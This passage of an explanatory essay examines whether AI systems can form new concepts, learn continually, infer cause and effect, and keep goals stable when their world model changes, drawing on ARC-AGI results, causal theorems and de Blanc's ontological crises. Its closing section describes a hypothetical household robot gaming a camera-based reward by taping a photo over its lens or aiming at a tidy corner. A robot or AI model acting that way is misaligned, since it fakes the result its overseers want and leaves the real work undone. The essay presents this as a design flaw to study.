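These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that training can produce only percepts. They are weaker evidence that a network can learn when to replace one description with another. Prediction error alone may even favour the wrong description. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Rewarding a network only for predicting orbits gives it no incentive to switch to forces, which physicists use because they also want to understand falling apples and tides.

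A direct test would give one network problems that suit different descriptions, without indicating which description to use. Vafa and colleagues came close in 2025 with a small test of three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt called these values only "outcomes". The researchers repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

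These models were trained on text that includes plenty of physics, so ignorance of Newton's law probably doesn't explain their failure. They apparently didn't recognise that the law applied to a list of unexplained numbers. Five solar systems and three models from 2025 are too little evidence to show that language models in general have this weakness. But it differs from the one Constantin described in 2017, and it matters more for an agent, which may have to work out for itself that its goal was stated in terms that no longer fit the situation.

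## Can an AI system form new concepts and go on learning?

A system can more easily choose between descriptions it already has than produce one that nobody has given it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, thinks current systems can hardly produce new descriptions and instead reuse concepts that people worked out and wrote down.

### Borrowed concepts

Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a small child who learns to think about chairs largely independently, and only then attaches the word "chair" to the idea. He calls such an idea "originary", meaning that the child is its source, even though billions of people had it before. He thinks a language model mostly copies its idea of a chair from people who already had that idea.

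Benson-Tilsen wrote in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that language models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". A language model can combine its concepts and draw conclusions from them, but it doesn't rebuild them when a new context requires it, so at some point it will miss an analogy that a person would follow. Its fluency can hide this. A person who speaks well about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can almost certainly recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer the same of a language model that speaks well about it, because training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data.

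The Othello network in the previous section formed an internal board that nobody had described to it, which rules out the strongest version of this claim, that networks only copy. Benson-Tilsen's essay allows for such cases, since he accepts that more training gives a model more partial concepts. He objects that this takes far too much data and rarely goes beyond what the data contain. That objection concerns how fast and how far networks learn, and it is much easier to defend.

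He gives two reasons why more training of the same kind might not help. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the false starts, so a model trained on their papers learns from the results of discovery but not the process. Developers also get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, whereas evolution could favour a genetic change that improved a mind over 20 years as readily as one that took effect in half a second.

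Reinforcement learning weakens the argument about unpublished false starts, because the model produces its own failed attempts and nobody has to write the process down. But a person or program still has to score each attempt fairly soon, so training is still biased towards short tasks.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, debated this with Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) and accepted much of it. Language models had explained textbook category theory to him flawlessly, then made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way, although he hadn't yet tried this with models trained to reason step by step. But he regarded the weakness as a matter of degree, and cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code. If the data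 were that 2 gives 7, 3 gives 10 and 5 gives 16, for example, the model would have to infer the rule "multiply by three and add one", because the data don't include it.

Benson-Tilsen replied that such a model already has multiplication and addition, and merely gives them a new name. Demski worried that critics can always reply this way, because once a machine has produced a new idea, they can describe it as a combination of old ones. The worry is fair, so a useful test has to specify in advance what would count as a new idea.

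They also disagreed about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and the entries have reached about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen took this as a sign of how much worse such models are. Demski had once expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible with so little data, and he pointed out that the entrants had small budgets. Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years no language model would match the leading ones with 300 times less training data, though he later thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

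Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic about language models in *A Bear Case* (2025). He pictured a model's competence as small regions scattered through the space of possible problems, each surrounding a problem whose solution appears in the training data. This would explain why a model can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even though anyone who could do the first could also do the second. He predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in certain fixed environments, but that they would fail outside them.

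### Research with existing ideas

Benson-Tilsen may be right about concepts, but most jobs rarely require new ones. An accountant or a programmer mainly applies ideas that a textbook or a colleague could explain. AI research matters more here than other work because it could give AI systems whatever ability they lack.

Demski's reply relies on what he calls the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining what people already know. Nobody has read more than a small fraction of the literature, so a system that could search all of it and combine the results would know a great deal that no person does. He also thinks AI research has had too few people to build what researchers design. A professor may have a design for a thinking machine that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. A model with no originality could still implement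 every published idea about AI, and people could then see which ones work.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that such help would speed up the important research by much more than a factor of two. He thought most researchers never have the kind of idea it needs, and a lucky few have just one. Suppose the next advance would take 100 months, 50 for programming and experiments and 50 for having the right idea. Making the programming and experiments ten times faster would reduce the total to 55 months, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if they took no time, having the idea would still take 50 months, so the speed-up can't exceed 2 unless the help also shortens that part.

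That limit holds only if faster experiments don't help people find the idea. Demski thinks they do help, because AI researchers can try things and see what works, and engineers freed from routine work have more time to think. He points to two changes in training since 2022: human feedback, which produced ChatGPT, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which produced reasoning models. Neither depended on a theory of how concepts work. Benson-Tilsen would answer that neither gave models the ability he has in mind, so they are poor evidence about how quickly people will find it. The exchange made Demski less confident that superintelligence will arrive early, though he still thought this much more likely than Benson-Tilsen did.

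### Measuring how fast a system learns

In 2019, François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which avoids arguing over what counts as creative. If one player reaches a certain level at chess after 500 games and another needs 5 million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

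His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that machines improved slowly. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

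Test-time training uses the examples in a puzzle to adjust a trained network's weights a little further before it answers. The method scored 53.5% in 2024. It also won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, with a score of 24%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and revises the proposal. Some entries applied the loop to the weights of tiny networks, which had as few as 7 million weights and no pretraining. Loops around commercial models scored higher but cost more. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, while the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a puzzle by repeatedly revising programs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models differ, so the loop may not account for the whole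 gain, but one would expect a search that uses existing ideas to involve more spending on trial and error.

High scores on these two tests have become harder to interpret. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that few kinds of puzzle are unfamiliar to it. ARC Prize believes this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one of its checks, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are the standard colours for these numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or named the test.

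### What fixed weights leave out

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single puzzle, but it doesn't build up knowledge from job to job the way an employee does. Systems in ordinary use normally don't do even this, so anything they learn has to be kept in files or in the context, the text they are currently processing.

The context can support real learning. If the household robot's owner explains that the pieces on the rug belong to a jigsaw, that explanation can affect every later decision while it remains in the context. But the context has a limited length. Demski says that while playing Pokémon, Claude had to keep summarising its context to free up space, and so lost the evidence that it was going round in circles. He expected longer contexts to help a lot with this kind of failure.

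Stored notes last longer, but they contain only what the system selected and could put into words. "Leave the jigsaw alone" is easy to write down, but how to hold a wet glass is much harder because it may depend on thousands of small adjustments. The system also has to find the right note later, which is difficult if it doesn't recognise that the new situation resembles the old one.

Retraining can store skills of this kind in the weights, but it may damage others. In the toy network from the first section, one training step towards "shelf" reduced the probability of "floor" from 67% to 52%, although nothing about floors had changed. Training a large network on a long run of new examples can erode old abilities in the same way, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can protect old abilities by mixing in old examples, but this makes each update a bigger job than it should be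 when the system only has to learn from an afternoon's work.

Continual learning is the ability to keep updating from experience without such losses. People who expect AGI soon often name it as the one thing still missing. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay lists it among several candidates for that missing piece, along with memory and self-play. He objects that having one working example of an idea is very different from having its most powerful form. A Go program that improves by playing against copies of itself uses self-play, but children's play is far richer. He also expects that a language model trained continually by today's methods would keep absorbing partial concepts slowly and still wouldn't pick up new analogies as quickly as people do.

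An AI system could learn continually without forming new concepts, or form them without continual learning. It could update its weights every night but learn only other people's ideas, or work out a new idea during a task and lose it when the task ended. Retaining experience is mostly an engineering problem, and companies can measure their progress on it, but it is hard even to agree on how to measure new concepts.

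### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests learning within a single task. Each environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and receives no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones. The designers checked that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps could not complete any level after the first.

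They also had a rule for novelty. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game has a 200-line solution, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the second game adds little. This rule only compares the games with one another, so it can't guarantee that a model has never trained on something like them.

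The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. The best of the leading models at the March release scored 0.50%, a figure that reflects a later rescoring. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under different conditions.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. The results below are for the same model at several levels of reasoning effort.

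| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparisons between models should use the standard column. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The Decoder attributes Sol's low score to the loss of its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored about three times as high when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. With those settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

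The weights are identical in both columns, but at maximum effort, preserving the reasoning raised Astra's score by 36 points. Much of its apparent failure to learn therefore came from losing what it had already worked out. In a game that people finish in 20 minutes or less, a well-managed context can apparently substitute for changing the weights. These games provide no evidence about whether it could do so in a job that lasts a year, which involves far more experience.

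With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. By Chollet's standard this is a major result, although the measure counts only moves in the game, not the thinking between them or what the model learned before the game began. A system that considered thousands of possible rules before pressing a key would get the same score as one that saw the answer immediately.

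In its notes, Astra made up a compact notation for each game. One line might record the length of every movable part, and another the order in which to extend or retract them. When ARC Prize let it write code in a separate test, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had told it that these parts or patrols existed, so its ideas of them were originary on a small scale. But it built those ideas from familiar concepts such as length, rotation and pursuit, because the designers restrict the games to basic knowledge of objects, space, simple physics and goal-directed behaviour. The games therefore require a player to combine old concepts quickly in new ways, and a player can get a perfect score without inventing a deep concept.

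This result counts more against Ruthenis's prediction than Benson-Tilsen's. Ruthenis expected models to fail reliably outside the environments they had trained on, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7% on private games unless the training included very similar games. Benson-Tilsen had warned that tests tend to consist of short tasks with clear feedback, and these games fit that description. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

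Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, were in use by late November 2026. Both appear in a weekly ranking reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). The ranking counts users' votes for the answers they prefer, so a high rank is no evidence that a model can handle novelty.

### New mathematics

Unlike a game, whose designer knows the answer, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one, the cycle double cover conjecture. It concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line would not cut off one part from another. The conjecture is that one can always choose closed loops in such a network so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because the outlines of its six faces are closed loops and each edge belongs to exactly two of them.

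A single success doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A more informative test is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, about 3%, on a fixed budget. Solving two problems that had defeated mathematicians would have been astonishing a few years earlier, but the model failed to solve the other 66.

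In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The 722 can't be compared with two out of 68, because they come from a different model and we can't tell from the total how many attempts failed.

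Lean proofs do answer one of Ruthenis's objections. He had dismissed earlier reports of AI discoveries partly because scientists chose the right hypothesis from several that a model had produced. A proof that passes a mechanical check doesn't depend on such a choice, although people may still have picked problems that were ripe for solving. He also conceded in his forecast that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, but solving two problems out of 68 is far from that.

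A correct proof can come from a long search that uses only old concepts. The checker would accept a proof that joins hundreds of known results in an order nobody had tried, as well as one that introduces a definition that makes a whole class of problems easier. Benson-Tilsen expected that for the next few years, language models would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as their own. Producing definitions is easy, as he has pointed out, since a short program could print every statement of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". A list of 100 properties gives 9,900 definitions, and a few might be useful, but it is hard to know which ones. The best evidence that a model's definitions are useful would be mathematicians adopting them for their own problems, which usually takes years.

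A more direct experiment would be to remove a concept from the training data and see whether the model can reinvent it. Benson-Tilsen once suggested doing this with angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation a body has. The model would still learn about ordinary momentum and rotation, and researchers would then give it a few examples and time to think. He later decided the proposal was too vague, because a concept like this is spread across many others. The researchers would have to decide, for instance, whether to remove the cross product, the operation physicists now use to calculate angular momentum. They would need to remove enough to keep the answer out of the data while leaving the mathematics needed to find it.

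## Can an AI system learn what its actions will cause?

An agent with the right concepts can still choose badly if it confuses what usually accompanies an action with what the action brings about. Suppose 1,000 people have the same illness, half of them severely. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
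| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases. Yet only 58% of the treated patients recovered (290 of 500), compared with 72% of the untreated patients (360 of 500). A system with no data on how ill the patients were will correctly predict that a treated patient is less likely to recover. But concluding that doctors should stop treating people would be wrong, because the doctors gave the treatment mostly to patients who were already likely to do badly.

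To choose, a doctor needs to know what would happen if everybody got the treatment, however ill they were. Mild cases, which are half the patients, would recover at a rate of 90% and severe cases at 50%, so 70% would recover overall. If nobody got the treatment, 60% would recover. Statisticians write the 58% as P(recovery | treatment), the probability of recovery given that we observe treatment. They write the 70% as P(recovery | do(treatment)), the probability given that somebody makes the treatment happen. Both figures average the same two recovery rates, but the 58% weights them by the mix among treated patients, who are 20% mild and 80% severe cases, while the 70% uses the even mix among all patients.

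Calculating the 70% took no experiment, but it did require knowing that severity came before treatment and that nothing else affected both the doctors' choice and the recovery. The table would be identical for a hospital where doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and where the treatment itself raised the share of patients who became severely ill from 20% to 80%. Yet treating everybody there would lower the recovery rate to 58%. More records of the same kind could never show which hospital they came from, but recording when each patient became severely ill would.

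### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. The first, association, covers predictions from observation, such as the 58%. The second, intervention, covers predictions of what follows from an action, such as the 70%. *What is causal inference?* (2022), an introduction for data scientists, places A/B tests, in which a company tries out a change and sees what happens, at this second level. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a particular case would have gone if something had been different.

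Even a perfect experiment can fail to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a severely ill patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. A trial might show that 50% of severely ill patients recover with treatment and 40% without. If the treatment never harms anyone, the 40% who would recover anyway are all among the 50% who recover with treatment, so the chance that she didn't need it is 80%. But the trial would give the same figures if the treatment saved 50% of the patients, all of whom would otherwise have stayed ill, and harmed a different 40%, who would have recovered without it. In that case, the chance that she didn't need the treatment would be zero.

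An agent deciding what to do next mainly needs the second level, intervention. Constantin called this kind of reasoning "counterfactual" in 2023, but comparing the likely results of two available actions requires only intervention probabilities.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that complete knowledge of the first level is almost never enough to answer every question on the second. Two worlds that look identical to an observer can respond differently to an action, as the two hospitals do. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (2025) uses this gap to challenge the Platonic Representation Hypothesis about converging networks. Networks could therefore agree perfectly about everything they had observed and still give bad advice.

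### Recorded data and cheap experiments

Constantin concluded that a system would not gain causal models from training on recorded data. It would have to intervene in the world, and she expected little investment in the robots that could do so. A commenter on *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* accepted the point about robots but asked why a system couldn't use video games instead. A program that presses a key at random and records what happens on the screen is running a randomised trial, and it can run millions of them at little cost.

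In *Rationalists are very good at epistemic rationality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one sceptic said that reinforcement learning can handle causality because it can perform practically unlimited experiments in toy worlds. He was still willing to bet that combining it with deep learning would not lead to human-level AI.

What a system learns in a toy world is hard to transfer to the real one. Constantin recalled in 2024 that training in simulation had a poor record in robotics. Software is much easier, because a program running on a test machine is the real program. A system can change a line of code, rerun the tests and learn what the change does, but nobody has a comparable copy of a hospital or a national economy to test actions on.

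Developers can also train the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate AI agents' working environments by predicting the next state. An agent can practise against this model, or developers can build the same predictive skill into the agent itself. The value of this practice depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the effects of actions. A simulator trained on the first hospital's records, with severity left out, would predict 58% recovery with treatment and 72% without. More practice could then make an agent more confident in withholding a treatment that works.

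This risk largely disappears if the records contain everything that affected the original choice of action. A software agent's logs can come close, since they can include all the text available to the agent. Hospital records rarely do, because a doctor may act on how a patient looks without writing it down.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Recorded data can include the results of experiments as well as observations. If a medical journal reports a randomised trial in which 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones recovered, a reader learns the effect of the treatment without treating anybody. Text on the internet includes many such reports, along with descriptions of people changing a faulty program and checking whether it now works.

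In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could also learn from recordings how to experiment. They built systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others, and changed the pattern of influences in every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The network learned only by imitating recordings of this program.

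In all the training rounds, changing D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where changing D was the best way to raise E, or where the best way worked through D. The network ran its experiments, found the new link and scored close to the maximum, whereas a network that had only memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched shortcuts such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. However, it had to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough.

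The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model wasn't told which. It first saw four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then discover by experimenting that the third feature mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

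These results undercut a claim by Pearl, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that a system optimising any property of observed data stays on the first level. Such a system can learn a method for reaching the second level and apply it once it can act. But it learned the method from an expert that already knew how to experiment. The systems it experimented on were also tiny, had no feedback loops, and came with a ready-made list of variables. A scientist usually has to work out what the variables are, so the problem of forming concepts remains.

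### What a robust agent must know

Experiments like these show that a network can learn some causal structure. Two theorems address whether a sufficiently capable agent could do without it.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied an agent that makes a decision, is told how its environment has changed, and must decide well again without retraining. They measured the agent's regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. They proved that if regret stays low across a sufficiently large range of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. For an agent with no regret, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments.

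The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a forecaster scores a point for each correct prediction of whether an untreated patient will recover. Someone then makes every patient severely ill, but gives a randomly chosen fraction q of them a cure that never fails. If 40% would recover without the cure, the recovery rate becomes 0.4 × (1 − q) + q. This passes 50% when q is one-sixth, and there the best forecast switches from "will not recover" to "will recover". An outsider who sees only where the switch occurs can calculate the 40%, which is the recovery rate that making everyone severely ill would cause. Other interventions reveal the other causal links in the same way.

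*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives an intuitive explanation of why an agent must take account of whatever directly affects its score, whatever affects those things, and so on, if it is to keep scoring well when conditions change.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, so it applies to forecasting who will recover but not to choosing whom to treat. Richens and Everitt think the result would extend to choices like the latter, since they made the restriction mainly to simplify the proof. The theorem also applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable. An agent that copes with changes to only some of them might have only part of the causal model, and even slight regret can hide weak causal links.

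### What an agent with many goals must know

The later theorem covers actions that do change the world, but it varies the agent's goals and leaves the world's rules alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, made these main assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state completely.
- The rules never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
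- The agent accepts goals that consist of several steps in order, or a choice between such sequences.
- For all such goals up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

They proved that the policy of any such agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions, contains an approximate model of what each action does in each state. One can extract this model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot has to push a door that sticks one time in ten, and it can choose between two goals: having the door stick at most k times in 100 pushes, or having it stick more often than that. As k increases, a competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first when k is around 10. The switch reveals roughly how often the door sticks, even if no part of the robot is labelled as a model of the door.

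The theorem also limits how wrong the extracted model can be. If P is the true probability of a result, n the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ the permitted failure rate relative to the best agent, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For the sticking door, with goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is about 4.5 percentage points. With goals of up to 10,001 steps it falls to about 0.45 points, so longer goals require a more accurate model.

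The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, the limit on the error for goals of 101 steps is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability of 0.1%. The theorem therefore allows a highly competent agent to have no idea that this can happen.

Richens and colleagues also found an exception for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can perform its task perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. For example, it can choose whichever of two buttons is more likely to open a door without estimating how likely either is to open it. An agent needs a model when it pursues goals over several steps.

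The 2025 theorem's assumptions don't hold in many ordinary situations. A robot that breaks a cup can't return to the state in which the cup was whole, and a doctor can't see everything inside a patient. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for agents that see only part of their surroundings. The 2025 theorem also establishes only that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

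Richens and colleagues point out that an agent in a world with fixed rules can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when somebody interferes with one of them, which is the case the 2024 theorem covers. Success at many tasks in one stable setting is therefore weaker evidence of causal understanding than success after the setting has changed.

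### From a theorem to a trained system

Both theorems show what an agent must know if it is already robust or general, but not that training will produce such an agent. A sceptic can accept both proofs and still argue that present methods won't yield general agents because they don't yield good causal models. An optimist can reply that developers train systems on increasingly varied tasks, which reward a system for acquiring a good causal model. Richens and Everitt also argue that varied tasks create this incentive, but add that the incentive isn't enough. If the training data fit two different causal models, as the hospital table does, no amount of optimisation will reveal which is true.

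Training succeeded in the one experiment that Richens and colleagues ran. Their world had 20 states and five actions, and the agent learned from a record of actions taken at random. With more training data, it achieved longer goals, and the model they extracted from it became more accurate. This worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about success. But random actions are experiments, so the record contained the kind of data that Constantin thought a system would need.

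The 2025 paper also gives a reason to expect general agents to be difficult to build. Training an agent that can handle a wide range of real tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world where those tasks take place. If nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the effects of its actions appear. A system can test a change to a program in seconds, but it may have to wait a year to find out whether a change to a school's timetable improved exam results. Such waits could delay general AI even if no new idea is needed.

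Written tests are a poor measure of how well current AI systems can learn about cause and effect. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large models already had the best scores on benchmarks of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning or repeating their training data. A model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in its training data, even if it couldn't discover the link itself.

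The ARC-AGI-3 games of 2026 avoid most of this problem, because a player has to find out what each key does by pressing it. GPT-6 Astra's success at them is good evidence that a trained system can learn the effects of its actions in a small, unfamiliar world.

The games don't test whether an AI system can work out cause and effect from records of what other people did, because the player chooses every action itself. Many ordinary jobs require this skill. A shop may cut its prices only when trade is slow, so its records will show low prices alongside low sales. A system advising the shop has to recognise that the slow trade came first, or propose trying different prices on randomly chosen days.

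## Can a goal stay the same when the picture of the world changes?

An agent that learns what its actions cause may also learn that its model of the world was wrong. Correcting the model can damage the agent's goal, because a utility function describes outcomes in the terms of a particular model. If a better model lacks those terms, the agent can no longer work out which outcomes are good.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its predictions improve, but its utility function still takes the movements of atoms as input, and the new model may not contain them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues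 that the agent has to resolve it before it can plan. Constantin's chess player, who wants to win on any kind of board, is an easier case because every position on one board has an exact counterpart on the others.

### Carrying a goal across a map

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one when both have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a table for each action gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two models must have the same actions and sensor readings, so they differ only in the hidden states that explain those readings.

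In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The right end has a utility of 1 and every other cell has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for a map that gives each new cell a probability of corresponding to each old cell, and a second map from old cells to new ones. To test a pair of maps, it translates a new cell into old cells, uses the old model to predict the result of a step, translates that prediction back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does this for every cell and both actions, repeats the process starting from the old cells, and checks that the translated cells produce the right sensor readings.

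De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. When the true result is certain, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gave it, the same quantity as the loss in language-model training. For example, suppose the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor. In the best maps de Blanc found, the middle cell corresponds about equally to old cells 2 and 3, so the old model predicts that the agent will reach old cell 3 or 4. Translating this prediction back gives a probability of only 36% to new cell 4, where the agent arrives. This step adds −ln(0.36), or about 1.02, to the total mismatch. A program adjusted both maps to make the total as small as it could, and de Blanc kept the best of ten attempts.

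The agent can now value each new cell at the average utility of the old cells it corresponds to. The last column below uses a different goal, which de Blanc did not consider.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
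| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with the original goal goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. Under the other goal, the middle cell counts as half a success, which is hard to interpret.

The value of one half hides a tie between two maps. Suppose the agent has to match each new cell with exactly one old cell. It can match the new middle cell with old cell 2 or old cell 3, and the two resulting maps fit equally well because they are mirror images. With the first map, only new cell 4 has a utility of 1. With the second, new cells 3 and 4 both do, so an agent that comes from the left and prefers shorter walks will stop at new cell 3. Old cell 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no cell in the new corridor is both. Choosing correctly requires knowing why somebody wanted the agent in old cell 3, for example to guard a door next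 to the right end.

A tie can also leave the goal completely undetermined. For example, an agent might be in a corridor of two cells where the sensors read the same in both and the only action is to move to the other cell. If the new model has the same structure, the agent can match the old cells to the new ones in either order with zero mismatch in predictions, but the two maps put the goal in opposite cells. De Blanc's method can't choose between them because he requires the map to depend only on how the models behave, not on the names of their states.

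He describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It reliably preserves a goal when the goal affects what the agent can observe, as the right end of the corridor does. Many things people care about, such as whether a friend is sincere, have much less effect on what anyone can observe.

### Goals about the world and goals about the sensors

An agent could avoid translation if its utility depended only on its sensor readings, since adopting a new model doesn't change the readings it has received. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

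Suppose software rates the household robot's camera view of the living room from 0 to 10, and the robot's utility is the rating it receives. An hour of tidying has a 70% chance of producing a 9 and a 30% chance of producing a 5, for an expected utility of 7.8. Taping a photograph of a spotless room over the lens produces a 10 every time. The robot will prefer the photograph as soon as its world model is good enough to predict this, so a better understanding of cause and effect makes its behaviour worse.

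If the utility function is instead defined over the state of the room, the same world model predicts that the socks will still be on the floor behind the photograph, so the plan earns no utility. The robot also has a reason to keep its lens clean, because it needs accurate readings to find the socks. But this utility function depends on the robot's concepts of socks and tidiness, so a change of ontology can disrupt it.

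Sensor readings make a poor goal even for a robot that never tampers with them. The robot gets credit only for what is in view, so it may score higher by keeping its camera on a tidy corner than by turning round to tidy the rest of the room. A new camera could also change what each reading means, which brings back the translation problem the design was supposed to avoid.

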